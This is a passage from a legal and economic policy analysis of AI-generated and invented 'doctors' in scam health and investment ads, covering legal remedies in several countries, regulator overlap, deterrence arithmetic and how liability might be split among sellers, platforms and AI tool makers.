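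But most doctors, unlike Rihanna and Irvine, don't make money from their images. Bosher, a law academic, thinks passing off is no use to people who don't trade on their image. The solicitor Fairhurst (2025), in *Common law*, expects the claim to work when a synthetic person promotes a product, but thinks lesser-known people get little protection. David Taylor-Robinson, the children's health researcher whose conference talk was altered to recommend a probiotic, would therefore have a harder case than a dermatologist in private practice, who has paying patients to lose. The trade mark attorney firm Murgitroyd warns in its guide *Using registered trade marks as a means to combat deepfakes* that these cases require high legal fees and generally aren't feasible for small infringements.

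CMS's *Deepfake ‘doctors’* (2026), a law firm's short note on the Taylor-Robinson case, lists defamation and privacy as other possible claims. For defamation, the doctor must show that the ad caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. An ad that shows them recommending a useless capsule could do that, since patients may think the doctor was paid to endorse it. But the evidence is hard to collect because the advertiser chooses who sees the ad, and the colleagues who would make the best witnesses are the least likely to believe it. Bosher adds that defamation cases are expensive and that most deepfakes are anonymous. A court can order a website to reveal who posted something, but the name on the account may be false.

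Privacy law mostly covers situations where a person could reasonably expect privacy. Taylor-Robinson was speaking at a conference, and the eye surgeon Divya Perumal suspects that the fake of her was made from her clinic's public YouTube videos.

Data protection law looks more promising. It protects obscure doctors as well as famous ones, and claimants don't have to prove goodwill or serious harm. Bosher doubts it would help with most deepfakes. She is probably right if the only target is an anonymous advertiser, since a demand to erase data has to reach whoever is using it. A claim against the platform avoids that problem. The *Russmedia* ruling supports such claims in the EU, but it doesn't bind British courts.

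Polish law gives victims more protection. Articles 23 and 24 of the Civil Code protect a person's image and good name, so a doctor whose likeness is copied can demand that the ad stop and claim an apology and compensation, even if the doctor doesn't do endorsements. Misusing someone's identity can also be a crime. But Furmańska thinks the hardest part is identifying the culprit and enforcing the victim's rights. The people making the fakes often work from outside Poland, and website ownership records are often secret. Even the maker of the advertised capsule may be innocent, because some fraudsters use a product only as bait to collect money or personal data.

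The UK may move towards the Polish approach. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a government report in 2026 found existing copyright and performers' rights inadequate for digital replicas, and the government will consider a new "personality right". Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported that actors including Judi Dench and Ian McKellen were still asking for one at the end of November. Bosher proposes a right that arises automatically, can't be signed away and lasts for 70 years after death. With that right, Taylor-Robinson wouldn't have to argue about goodwill, but he would still need someone to sue.

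People impersonated in these ads can sue the platform that ran them. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta over Facebook ads that made him appear to endorse gummies containing CBD, a cannabis compound. A federal appeals court partly revived the case in 2026 because he had pointed to enough red flags in the ads that Meta could have known about the misuse (Law360, *3rd Circ. Revives Huckabee Likeness Suit Over Meta CBD Ads*). In August a judge let the case go ahead (MediaPost, *Meta Must Face Huckabee Suit Over Fake CBD Endorsements*, 2026). A little-known doctor would find it harder to show red flags, because a reviewer has no reason to recognise her. The American Medical Association considers existing US privacy, employment and intellectual property law inadequate to protect physicians whose likenesses are copied. It wants legal duties on platforms and enforcement by an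 agency such as the FTC (Narang, *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*, 2026).

### Who complains about "Dr L"?

In October 2026 an Australian fact-checker found a company running more than 200 ads on Meta's platforms for an antifungal gel pen. In some, a woman called "Dr L" recommends the pen over pharmacy products. In another, a man in a blue medical uniform sits in front of a chart headed "ANOTOLMARY FOOT" that shows four toes. Summers ran the videos through Google's detector, which confirmed that Google's AI had made or edited them (*Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*). The seller's website listed an email address but no postal address or phone number.

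As with Elizabeth Hartman, any complaint has to come from someone other than the doctor. A buyer has lost only the price of a gel pen and would first have to find the company. A rival pharmacy brand would gain little from winning a case against a company that can reopen under another name.

Sometimes the seller has also used a real brand without permission, and then the brand's owner has a claim. *Dubiose Werbung auf Meta-Plattformen* (Auer, Trell and Brugger, 2025), a study by an Austrian technology institute, covers 4,632 Facebook ads that misused the names or faces of doctors and celebrities between January and July 2025. Many imitated television news programmes or used the logos of well-known shops. If a seller puts an invented doctor in a copy of a real broadcaster's news studio, the broadcaster can still sue over its trade mark, but no brand owner has a claim when an ordinary avatar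 appears against a plain white background.

### Defendants with no address

The Indian heart surgeon Devi Shetty and his hospital company went to court in 2024 over the misuse of his name and likeness. Delhi High Court's *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026) lists three Facebook pages among the defendants, including one called "QDD - Milano Nightlife TV", and gives the address of all three as "N/A". The court made an interim order in November 2024. By the time of the judgment, in October 2026, the plaintiffs were no longer asking for costs or for damages, which would have been hard to collect from a page with no listed address.

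Finding the company behind an ad doesn't always help. Karan Rajan, a surgeon with five million TikTok followers, told EBU Spotlight that he asked the seller to stop using his likeness, and it blocked him.

Auer and her colleagues tried to trace sellers by placing orders. They chose ten products, but only two arrived. Some sellers had opaque payment terms or wouldn't ship to Austria, and several products came from the same supplier. Laboratory tests found neither of the two dangerous, though one label claimed 500 mg of turmeric extract in a capsule that held 300 mg in total.

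Much of the evidence pointed to Geberich OÜ, a company in Estonia. A German consumer organisation had already warned about its advertising in 2024, but Geberich said it wasn't behind the ads. The organisation did get Geberich to promise to stop claiming on its official website that its products were registered with the health ministry. But the promise covered only that website, the one Geberich admitted was its own. The fake celebrity doctors appeared on other sites that named no company, and investigators could connect those sites to Geberich only by buying something.

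A denial like Geberich's is hard to disprove, and in an affiliate scheme it may be true. Medvi, the American telehealth company, also blamed an affiliate. The best evidence would be the seller's own records of commission payments, which are often in another country. An authority in Vienna or London can ask its foreign counterpart for help, but a single supplement ad is unlikely to justify the work.

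Sellers can also save their worst claims for a phone call, which an ad archive doesn't record. Most of the Austrian orders required a phone number, and a salesperson usually called within minutes. One salesperson said that a customer could halve their blood pressure medicine after a three-month course of the supplement. This is first-hand evidence that sellers encourage people to cut back on treatment, although it doesn't show that anyone did.

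### One ad, many regulators

The first test ad would concern a different British authority depending on which part of it an official looked at.

| Feature of the ad | Main UK authority |
|---|---|
| An invented endocrinologist recommends a supplement | The ASA, or the Competition and Markets Authority in a serious case |
| She cites her own recommendation in a health claim for a food | The local council |
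| She says the capsule treats diabetes | The MHRA |
| Her face belongs to a real doctor | The data protection regulator |
| The same page promotes the trading app | The FCA |
| The platform fails to control fraudulent ads | Ofcom, once the duties are in force |
| The seller takes the money and sends nothing | The police |

ASA's *2025 objectives and kpis* records joint work with the competition, financial, medicines and pharmacy regulators. But anyone reporting an ad still has to choose which body to contact first, and there are three options for medicines advertising alone. MHRA's *Advertising investigations* (2026) directs people to its own advertising unit or to one of two industry bodies, depending on whether the medicine needs a prescription and who the ad is aimed at.

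Sharing cases can also move them to an authority with weaker powers. The MHRA's *Annual Report 2021* says that its advertising investigations fell from 207 in 2019 to 53 in 2021 because the agency referred most cases about social media ads for Botox-type products, prescription weight-loss treatments and injectable vitamins to the ASA. Referral makes sense for a high-street clinic, which will usually change its ad after a complaint, but it does little about an anonymous seller, because the ASA can't fine anyone.

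South Korea has less of this problem, since a single ministry regulates food, medicines and cosmetics.

### The next face

Auer's institute is a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its reports priority. It reported 110 Facebook pages to Meta. Meta answered within two days that it couldn't tell which specific ads the institute meant, and the pages stayed online. When the institute reported individual ads instead, Meta removed all of them within two working days. (The study also says that reports by trusted flaggers generally take several weeks, so two days may be unusually fast.)

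Reporting individual ads doesn't work at this scale. Each report can contain at most 20 web addresses, so the 4,632 ads would have needed 232 reports, and the pages could have replaced the ads in the meantime. The Austrian television doctor Siegfried Meryn, whose face appears in many of the ads, says on his website that he has found no effective legal remedy. The ads are online only briefly, and he can't find out who is behind them.

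Some sellers prevent reviewers from seeing the ad. With a technique called cloaking, a link leads to a harmless website when opened from Meta's ad archive but to the sales page when tapped in a Facebook feed. Meta's tool for showing different versions of an ad to different people has a similar effect, because the version that appears first in the archive can be harmless. Sellers also take over established accounts. The verified page of Joey Kelly, a German musician, ran more than 300 of the ads between April and June 2025 and reached 2.35 million people.

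Eckart von Hirschhausen, a physician and science journalist, won the Frankfurt ruling against Meta. Meta had removed one deepfake when he reported it but took down a nearly identical one only after a second report, according to heise online's *Doctor wins in court*. The ruling also covers copies with a new crop or colour filter. His lawyers at SKW Schwarz say the court considered it technically possible for Meta to find the copies itself.

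Auer and colleagues still counted 14 pages with variations of his name. In the first seven months of 2025, these pages ran about 150 ads with a combined reach of more than a million. Some of those ads may have run before the ruling in March, and others may have had new scripts. If the seller switches to another doctor, someone has to send a first report again, and if that doctor is invented, nobody has a personal reason to send it.

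### How big would the fine have to be?

A seller who cares only about money will run an unlawful ad if the expected fine is smaller than the gain. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance of being caught and made to pay, the fine deters the seller only if

p × F ≥ G.

Suppose a campaign with the invented endocrinologist makes a $200,000 profit and the seller has a 5% chance of being caught. Both numbers are assumptions, because nobody publishes reliable figures for either. The fine would have to be at least $4 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.05) to cancel the seller's expected profit.

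New York's penalties for unlabelled synthetic performers are far below that. If the campaign consisted of 100 ads and each counted as a violation, the penalties would total $496,000 ($1,000 for the first ad and $5,000 for each of the other 99). If the seller had a 5% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $24,800, about an eighth of the profit. The state would have to catch about 40% of such sellers for the penalty to deter them. Whether each ad counts separately is also unsettled, and if the whole campaign is one violation, the expected cost falls to $50.

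Making the seller repay the profit isn't enough either. A seller who has to give back $200,000 one time in twenty still keeps 95% of it on average. A fine on top of repayment would have to be $3.8 million to bring the average profit to zero.

Many sellers couldn't pay that much. TruHeight and its owners, for example, had to pay only $750,000 of their $4 million judgment. If a fraudulent supplement seller paid the same share, the fine would have to exceed $21 million on paper to have the same effect. Fines based on turnover can also be too small to deter fraud. The UK's competition authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to a large company with mostly honest sales. But a company with a 30% profit margin that gets all its customers from fake doctors would lose only a third of a year's profit to a 10% fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

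Authorities can also lower the necessary fine by catching more sellers or getting ads removed sooner. If they caught half the sellers instead of 5%, the fine would fall from $4 million to $400,000. If the $200,000 came in evenly over 100 days and the platform stopped the campaign after ten, the profit would be $20,000, and the necessary fine would again be $400,000, even with only 5% of sellers caught. The formula leaves out prison, which may deter a seller who lives in the country concerned, and the cost of making new ads, which AI has made very low.

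### What regulators have managed so far

Reports of suspected scam ads to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rose by about half, from 1,691 in 2024 to 2,589 in 2025, but the alerts it sent to platforms fell slightly, from 177 to 169 (*A year in scams*, 2024 and 2025 editions). These figures don't give a detection rate, because many people may report the same ad and some reports will be mistaken. Only ten of the 2025 alerts concerned deepfake videos, all about cryptocurrency. The ASA says many more of the scam ads seemed to use AI in some form, including pictures of company owners who don't exist.

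Platforms responded to the ASA's alerts within its 48-hour deadline 96% of the time in 2025, up from 70% the year before. But the 48 hours begin when the ASA sends the alert, and by then the ad may have been running for weeks. The South Korean distributor with the AI doctor kept selling for about six months after the first takedown request.

The ASA does much better with ordinary advertisers. Its *Annual Report 2025* counts 22,383 ads that companies changed or withdrew because of the regulator's work. Most of those companies presumably wanted to keep advertising under their own names.

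The MHRA pursues illegal sellers of medicines more forcefully. In 2025 its criminal enforcement unit disrupted more than 1,500 websites and social media accounts, removed more than 1,200 posts and denied criminals more than £2.1 million in assets, according to Chemist+Druggist's *MHRA seized £45m in illegally traded drugs in 2025*. Kilo, the Lithuanian company behind Dr. Hartman, spent roughly that much in a month on Facebook ads for a single product, if a former employee's figures are right. The MHRA's advertising work is much smaller in scale. Chemist+Druggist's *Weight loss POMs remain at centre of MHRA ad investigations* reports 13 decisions against advertisers in one July, nine of them about weight-loss medicines.

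No regulator seems to publish how many of its staff work on synthetic experts or how much it has collected in fines for them. The ten British alerts about deepfake videos in a year are few compared with the 4,632 ads that three researchers found in Germany and Austria in seven months. The comparison is rough, since the countries differ, one alert can cover several ads, and not all of the 4,632 were deepfakes. But it suggests that the 5% chance of being caught used in the calculation may be too high.

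## How should liability be divided?

Under almost every theory of liability, the seller pays first, because it profits from the invented doctor and could stop using her at any time. People disagree about who should pay when the seller has disappeared or has no money. The platform sold the advertising space, the avatar company made the video and the model provider supplied the technology, and each can argue that someone else made the false claim.

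### Who lied, and who could have prevented it?

Courts have traditionally focused on whoever made the false statement. In the first test ad, that is the affiliate who wrote the endocrinologist's lines, and the seller if it approved or ordered them. The platform only repeated the claim, and the law has long struggled with how to treat those who repeat false statements. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, explains that American defamation law holds newspapers responsible for what they print because they edit it, while booksellers are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the libel.

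In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a bookseller. Four years later a state court treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper because Prodigy screened users' messages to keep the service family-friendly, which made it liable for the bad messages it missed. Congress reversed that result with Section 230 the following year.

In their economic study *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that courts should ask what a platform is capable of preventing. If courts instead ask what the platform has done in the past, it can protect itself from liability by doing less.

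In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to do so. In an essay for The Point (2026), Anya Schiffrin and the economist Joseph Stiglitz apply this test to deepfake scam ads. They conclude that Meta is often the "cheapest cost avoider" because it receives the complaints, sees how advertisers behave across its service and controls what people see.

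Calabresi's test places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Taken literally, it points to the seller, who can prevent the harm at no cost by not inventing a doctor. Spier and Van Loo accept this, but their case for platform liability starts with wrongdoers who have little reason to care about the harm they cause because courts can't reach them or they can't pay. It is more useful to ask which of the parties a court can reach could prevent the harm most cheaply.

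The buyer is a poor candidate for liability. SmarterArticles cites a review of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants, in which people told real media from fakes about 55.5% of the time. Buyers could search a medical register, but each would have to do it separately, whereas a platform could check the doctor once.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, worked out when the law should make third parties responsible for stopping other people's misconduct. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Zittrain quotes his four conditions, which are roughly these:

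1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little incentive of its own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper, such as honest advertisers who would have to wait for approval.

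Platforms meet the first two conditions. Anonymous supplement sellers are so unlikely to be caught that ordinary fines don't deter them, and platforms earn money from the ads. According to Fortune (2025), Meta was willing to give up at most 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million, to act against suspicious advertisers. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from ads it thought carried "higher legal risk".

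Platforms only partly meet the third condition, because a seller refused by one can try another. Newsroom America's *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports the same complaint from the watchdog Check My Ads. Because sellers can switch in this way, there is good reason to apply any duty to all the large platforms.

Whether platforms meet the fourth condition depends on what the law requires of them. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who follow a client's affairs closely. A platform can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply by asking for a company registration or a doctor's licence number. Judging whether a capsule lowers blood sugar is a chaperone's job and costs much more.

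Avatar tools fail the third condition because a seller can use a rival tool, download an open model or hire an actor. Model providers often fail the fourth as well because they never see the script. The seller is a very good gatekeeper for its affiliates. At almost no cost, it can withhold commission until the affiliate supplies the doctor's name and registration number.

| Party | Did it make the false statement? | Cheap precaution | Main difficulty |
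|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Yes, if it wrote, ordered or approved the script | Checking the doctor before paying commission | May be abroad or have no money |
| Affiliate | Yes | Not inventing the doctor | Often anonymous |
| Platform | Usually not, unless its own tools wrote part of the ad | Checking the advertiser, and any named expert, before the ad runs | Sellers can move to another platform |
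| Avatar tool | It supplied the face and voice, and sometimes the words | Captioning invented doctors who endorse products | Sellers can use other software |
| Model provider | Rarely | Marking output and keeping records | Often sees neither the script nor the customer |

These precautions also affect each other. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article about securities fraud, criticises earlier scholars for studying gatekeepers one at a time when several, such as lawyers, bankers and accountants, work on the same deal. A second check of a doctor's registration by the avatar tool adds little if the platform has already done one, but no company will check if each assumes that another has.

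### Should only the advertiser pay?

US law comes close to this position because Section 230 blocks most claims against platforms. Its defenders worry about the cost of lawsuits as much as about damages. National Taxpayers Union's *How Section 230's Liability Shield Enables Commerce Online* cites an estimate that a typical small technology startup has about $55,000 a month to spend. Getting even a frivolous dispute over content moderation dismissed early can cost between $15,000 and $80,000, so a new avatar company could spend more than its monthly budget on a case it wins. This is a fair argument for protecting small companies, but it does little to justify protecting companies as large as Meta.

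The strongest objection to holding the advertiser liable is that the advertiser often can't be identified. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of a database of AI incidents, found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of cases, and that 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. This suggests that anonymity is mostly a deepfake problem, though the study doesn't report how many deepfakes have unknown makers.

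Defenders can reply that governments should spend more on catching sellers. In the economic model in *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025), platform liability is unnecessary if harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do and the law makes them pay. If they can't pay for all of it, making the platform liable for the rest gives it a reason to raise its prices and audit its customers.

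So more enforcement could work against a registered company like Kilo but would do little about the offshore trading app. Customers may never sue even a solvent seller, since few people go to court over a bottle of capsules. For harms of this kind, Spier and Van Loo suggest awarding damages above the victims' actual losses or having public agencies bring cases.

### Should platforms pay after a complaint?

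The EU already makes platforms liable if they leave an illegal ad up after someone reports it. Consumer Reports' *Scams and Platforms* (2026) calls for strict deadlines for answering good-faith reports, among other duties. Spier and Van Loo think a notice rule may suit cases where platforms would find it particularly hard to detect the problem themselves.

The main objection to holding platforms liable is that they may remove honest ads. A platform that risks damages for leaving an ad up, but little for taking it down, may remove anything that somebody complains about. A rival could get an honest pharmacist's video taken down by reporting it as AI-generated. American copyright law has a similar notice system, and many commentators think it leads platforms to remove lawful material. YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated.

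Spier and Van Loo answer that platforms lose money when they remove too much, and that courts could adjust the damages. In their example, some content causes 40 of harm, gives other users 15 of benefit and earns the platform 30. Society gains from keeping it, because the total benefit of 45 is more than the harm. A platform that had to pay 40 would remove it, since it earns only 30. If the damages were the harm minus the benefit to other users (40 − 15 = 25), the platform would keep it.

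This adjustment makes little difference for synthetic doctors, because viewers gain almost nothing from a false medical endorsement and the damages would stay close to the full harm. The main risk is that the platform mistakes an honest ad for a fake one. A quick appeal and a penalty for false reports would reduce that risk, and an advertiser who wins the appeal can run the ad again.

Notice rules also work badly for invented doctors because nobody has a personal reason to report them, and buyers who lost money before the first report would get nothing. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a possible remedy from finance, in which gatekeepers must pass early warning signs to a single regulator. This leaves them less room to avoid responsibility by not looking for those signs. Under such a rule, Meta would have to report the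 suspected scammers it now charges more instead of banning.

### What does the American Medical Association want?

The AMA's 2026 framework combines several of these positions. Advertisers and digital health companies would have to verify a doctor's consent before using the doctor's identity. Platforms, hospitals, health systems and AI vendors would "share responsibility" for preventing misuse, with clear labels and a quick way to report and remove health deepfakes. Platforms and institutions would also keep logs of how content was made and distributed, and a federal agency could demand those records, seek penalties and publish a yearly report. Doctors would not have to monitor the internet for copies of themselves.

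According to Narang, the AMA also supports the notice-and-removal duties in the Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images published without consent, and the proposed NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital replicas of themselves.

The framework assigns tasks well, but it doesn't specify who must compensate a patient who has bought the capsule. "Shared responsibility" could mean equal shares, shares based on fault or liability for the whole loss. The framework also mostly protects real doctors. It covers the endocrinologist in the first test ad mainly because the AMA wants to stop AI-generated content from using health professionals' titles. Taken literally, that ban would also stop a licensed avatar of a real cardiologist from using the title, although Henry, in *Deepfake "doctors" are a problem*, writes that AMA policy recognises the technology's benefits for medical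 education. Limiting the ban to avatars that don't represent a consenting, qualified person would solve the problem. The framework doesn't cover the "former fund manager" at all.

### Should platforms pay for ads from advertisers they never checked?

Under this proposal, a platform that skips the check takes on the advertiser's liability. This rule falls between strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, and negligence, under which it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Spier and Van Loo note that strict liability makes cases simpler but probably more numerous, while negligence cases are fewer and harder to decide. Under a rule about unverified advertisers, courts would decide a simple question, whether the platform did the check, and the platform could easily avoid liability by doing it.

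The leading American bill, the SCAM Act, is milder. Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced it in February 2026. According to PYMNTS, it would make large social media companies verify advertisers with a government ID, or confirm that a business legally exists, before running their ads. Platforms would also have to take "reasonable steps" against fraudulent ads, and the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says the bill would strengthen enforcement by the FTC and the states. The American Bankers Association, whose members often deal with victims after they have lost their money, supports the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Check My Ads backs a model state bill, the SAFE Platforms Act, and also wants identity checks before any ad runs.

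Consumer Reports supports the SCAM Act, but wrote in its *Letter to FTC and state AGs re FB scams* (2025) that Meta "should not be strictly liable for all illegal activity on its platforms". It did say that Meta had failed to take reasonable and cost-effective steps. It also thinks a statutory duty would avoid Section 230, because the platform would be liable for its own failure to check and not for the advertiser's words. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a related proposal by Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, who would give platforms immunity only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful activity.

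Opponents can object on free speech grounds, since a check also applies to honest advertisers, including some with good reasons to stay anonymous. The SCAM Act regulates the sale of ads rather than what users say, which the law firm Fox Rothschild describes as a way to avoid direct conflict with Section 230. A rule covering only health and investment ads would better address the free speech objection, because it would leave out political campaigns and most charities.

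The other serious objection is the burden on small advertisers. A herbalist who spends $200 a month on ads may give up advertising if the platform requires documents, a fee and a week's wait. The platform could absorb the fee, and the herbalist would need to submit the documents only once if platforms accepted each other's checks. Whether the remaining burden is justified depends on how many advertisers are frauds.

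### An illustrative example: checking 1,000 advertisers

These figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose 1,000 new health advertisers join a platform, and checking each one costs $50, or $50,000 in total. Twenty are fraudulent, and each would cost buyers $60,000, which is what 1,200 people would lose on a $50 product. If the checks stop half of the twenty, buyers save

20 × 0.5 × $60,000 = $600,000.

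The net gain is $550,000. The checks pay for themselves as long as the number of fraudulent advertisers, n, satisfies

n × 0.5 × $60,000 ≥ $50,000,

which means that n must be at least 1.67. With two fraudulent advertisers in the thousand, the checks save $60,000 and are just worth doing. With only one, they save $30,000 and lose money overall.

That looks like a very safe margin, but it depends on the other assumptions.

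| Assumption changed | Fraudulent advertisers per 1,000 needed for the checks to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Checks stop 29% of the frauds instead of half | 3 |
| Half of the prevented losses reappear on other platforms or in other countries | 4 |
| Each check also costs the advertiser $100 in time and paperwork | 5 |
| Each fraud would cost buyers $5,000 instead of $60,000 | 20 |
| All of these at once | 207 |

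The 29% comes from Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which measured scam ads, not buyers' losses. Under all the pessimistic assumptions together, more than a fifth of new advertisers would have to be frauds for checks to be worthwhile. Checks therefore make most sense where losses are large. Victims of the Tbilisi call centre lost nearly $6,000 each on average, so about ten of them would account for a $60,000 loss, while a fraudulent supplement seller would need many more customers to cause the same loss.

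An identity check would let through a registered company that invents its doctors, as Kilo did. The assumption that half are stopped is therefore more plausible if the platform also asks for the doctor's registration number. Platforms must also check the real advertiser behind an agency. A reporter whose experiment appeared in the Taipei Times learned that ads placed through Meta's official agency partners could get extra protection, such as a human review before Meta removed a flagged ad.

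In the example, the platform spends the $50,000 and buyers keep the $600,000, so the platform has no financial reason to do the checks voluntarily. Real figures suggest a similar mismatch. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus lost revenue. Shopifreaks' *Meta created a playbook to fend off government scrutiny*, a newsletter summary of Reuters' reporting, says Meta internally cited estimates of $63 billion a year in harm to consumers from scam ads. If that is roughly right, preventing a little over 3% of one year's harm would offset the $2 billion.

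Liability for users' scam losses would change Meta's financial incentives. One of its internal analyses found that rules imposing such liability in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion, according to Carrier Management.

### Should AI tools have to refuse or mark?

The EU, California and China already require many toolmakers to mark their output, and the *People's Daily* wants Chinese tools to restrict requests to generate doctors who sell products. In the US, Consumer Reports suggests going further, with identity checks for people who use voice and image cloning services and a duty on those services to monitor for misuse.

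The strongest objection to a duty to refuse concerns open models. Nobody can refuse requests to a model running on the affiliate's own laptop, so the duty might in practice become a duty not to publish the model. Zittrain predicted a version of this dispute in 2006, when he expected that people with no central service to blame would blame software developers and ask for programs that developers could recall or change after users had them. The Supreme Court had just ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, and he thought the decision had no practical effect on the spread of such software.

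Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the duty to companies that host the tool and see the script. Requiring these companies to caption invented doctors, rather than refuse to generate them, would also answer much of the free speech objection.

Toolmakers also say that liability discourages innovation, but the evidence Spier and Van Loo review is mixed. In one study of American manufacturers, low to moderate liability was associated with more research spending, and high liability was associated with less. A study of medical devices found fewer new patents where the law capped some damages. These findings support modest duties for avatar companies more than they support making them pay for every fraud their customers commit.

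### Should the buyer be able to claim everything from one company?

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a $100,000 loss.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a victim who loses $100,000 is 1% at fault, one defendant is 1% at fault and a second defendant is 98% at fault. Under joint liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant who is 1% at fault. Under proportionate liability, that defendant owes $1,000.

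They also asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to divide the blame in stories about harm from generative AI, including a cloned-voice kidnapping scam and a weight-loss plan. About 36% of them blamed the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or to the person who had used the tool in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

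In an advertising case, the affiliate would be the person using the tool. If jurors shift blame from the AI to an affiliate who has vanished, buyers cannot recover that share of their losses under proportionate liability. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The participants worked alone online and none of the stories was about advertising, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

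The obvious objection to joint liability is that it is unfair to whichever company has money. A platform with 5% of the fault could have to pay all the damages, and its right to recover from an offshore seller would be worth little. Some US states limit joint liability to defendants with at least 50% or 51% of the fault, but that rule would exempt the platform in nearly every case, since most jurors would presumably blame the seller more.

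Unlike a buyer, a platform deals with the advertiser before the ad runs, so it can protect itself by demanding identification, a deposit or a higher price from risky sellers. Requiring proof of carelessness before holding a platform or toolmaker liable would protect those that had done sensible checks.

### The two test cases under each position

Suppose, again for illustration, that each test ad cost its buyers $60,000. The capsule's seller can pay $20,000, but neither the trading app's owner nor the people who made the videos can be found. The platform checked neither advertiser. A viewer reported each ad after its buyers had lost $40,000, but the platform left both running. Both videos came from a subscription avatar tool that received the full script.

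| Position | Endocrinologist's supplement ad | "Former fund manager" ad |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser alone | The seller and affiliate are liable. Buyers recover $20,000. | The app's owner is liable. Buyers recover nothing. |
| Platform after a complaint | The platform also owes the losses after the report. Buyers recover up to $40,000. | The platform owes the losses after the report. Buyers recover $20,000. |
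| Platform for unverified advertisers | The platform pays what the seller can't. Buyers recover $60,000. | The platform pays everything. Buyers recover $60,000. |
| Duties on tools | The avatar company may owe a fine for failing to refuse or caption the video. Buyers still recover $20,000. | The avatar company may owe a fine. Buyers recover nothing. |
| Joint liability | Buyers recover $60,000 from any careless company, which can reclaim up to $20,000 from the seller. | Buyers recover $60,000 from any careless company, which can reclaim a share only from another careless company. |

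The model provider owes buyers nothing in most of these outcomes. It might owe a fine if it failed to mark its output, and it would be jointly liable only if someone proved it had been careless.

The choice of rule matters more for the investment ad, where buyers recover between nothing and the full $60,000 depending on the rule. The supplement seller is solvent, so the amount buyers recover varies less. If that seller could pay the whole loss, buyers would be fully compensated under every rule.

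The last two ways of making platforms pay for the whole loss give different results once the platform has done its checks. If the platform had confirmed the identity of the affiliate behind the capsule ad, it would owe nothing under the rule on unverified advertisers. Under joint liability, buyers could still argue that a careful platform would have asked for the endocrinologist's registration number. For the trading app, a check with the financial regulator would have stopped the ad before anyone lost money.
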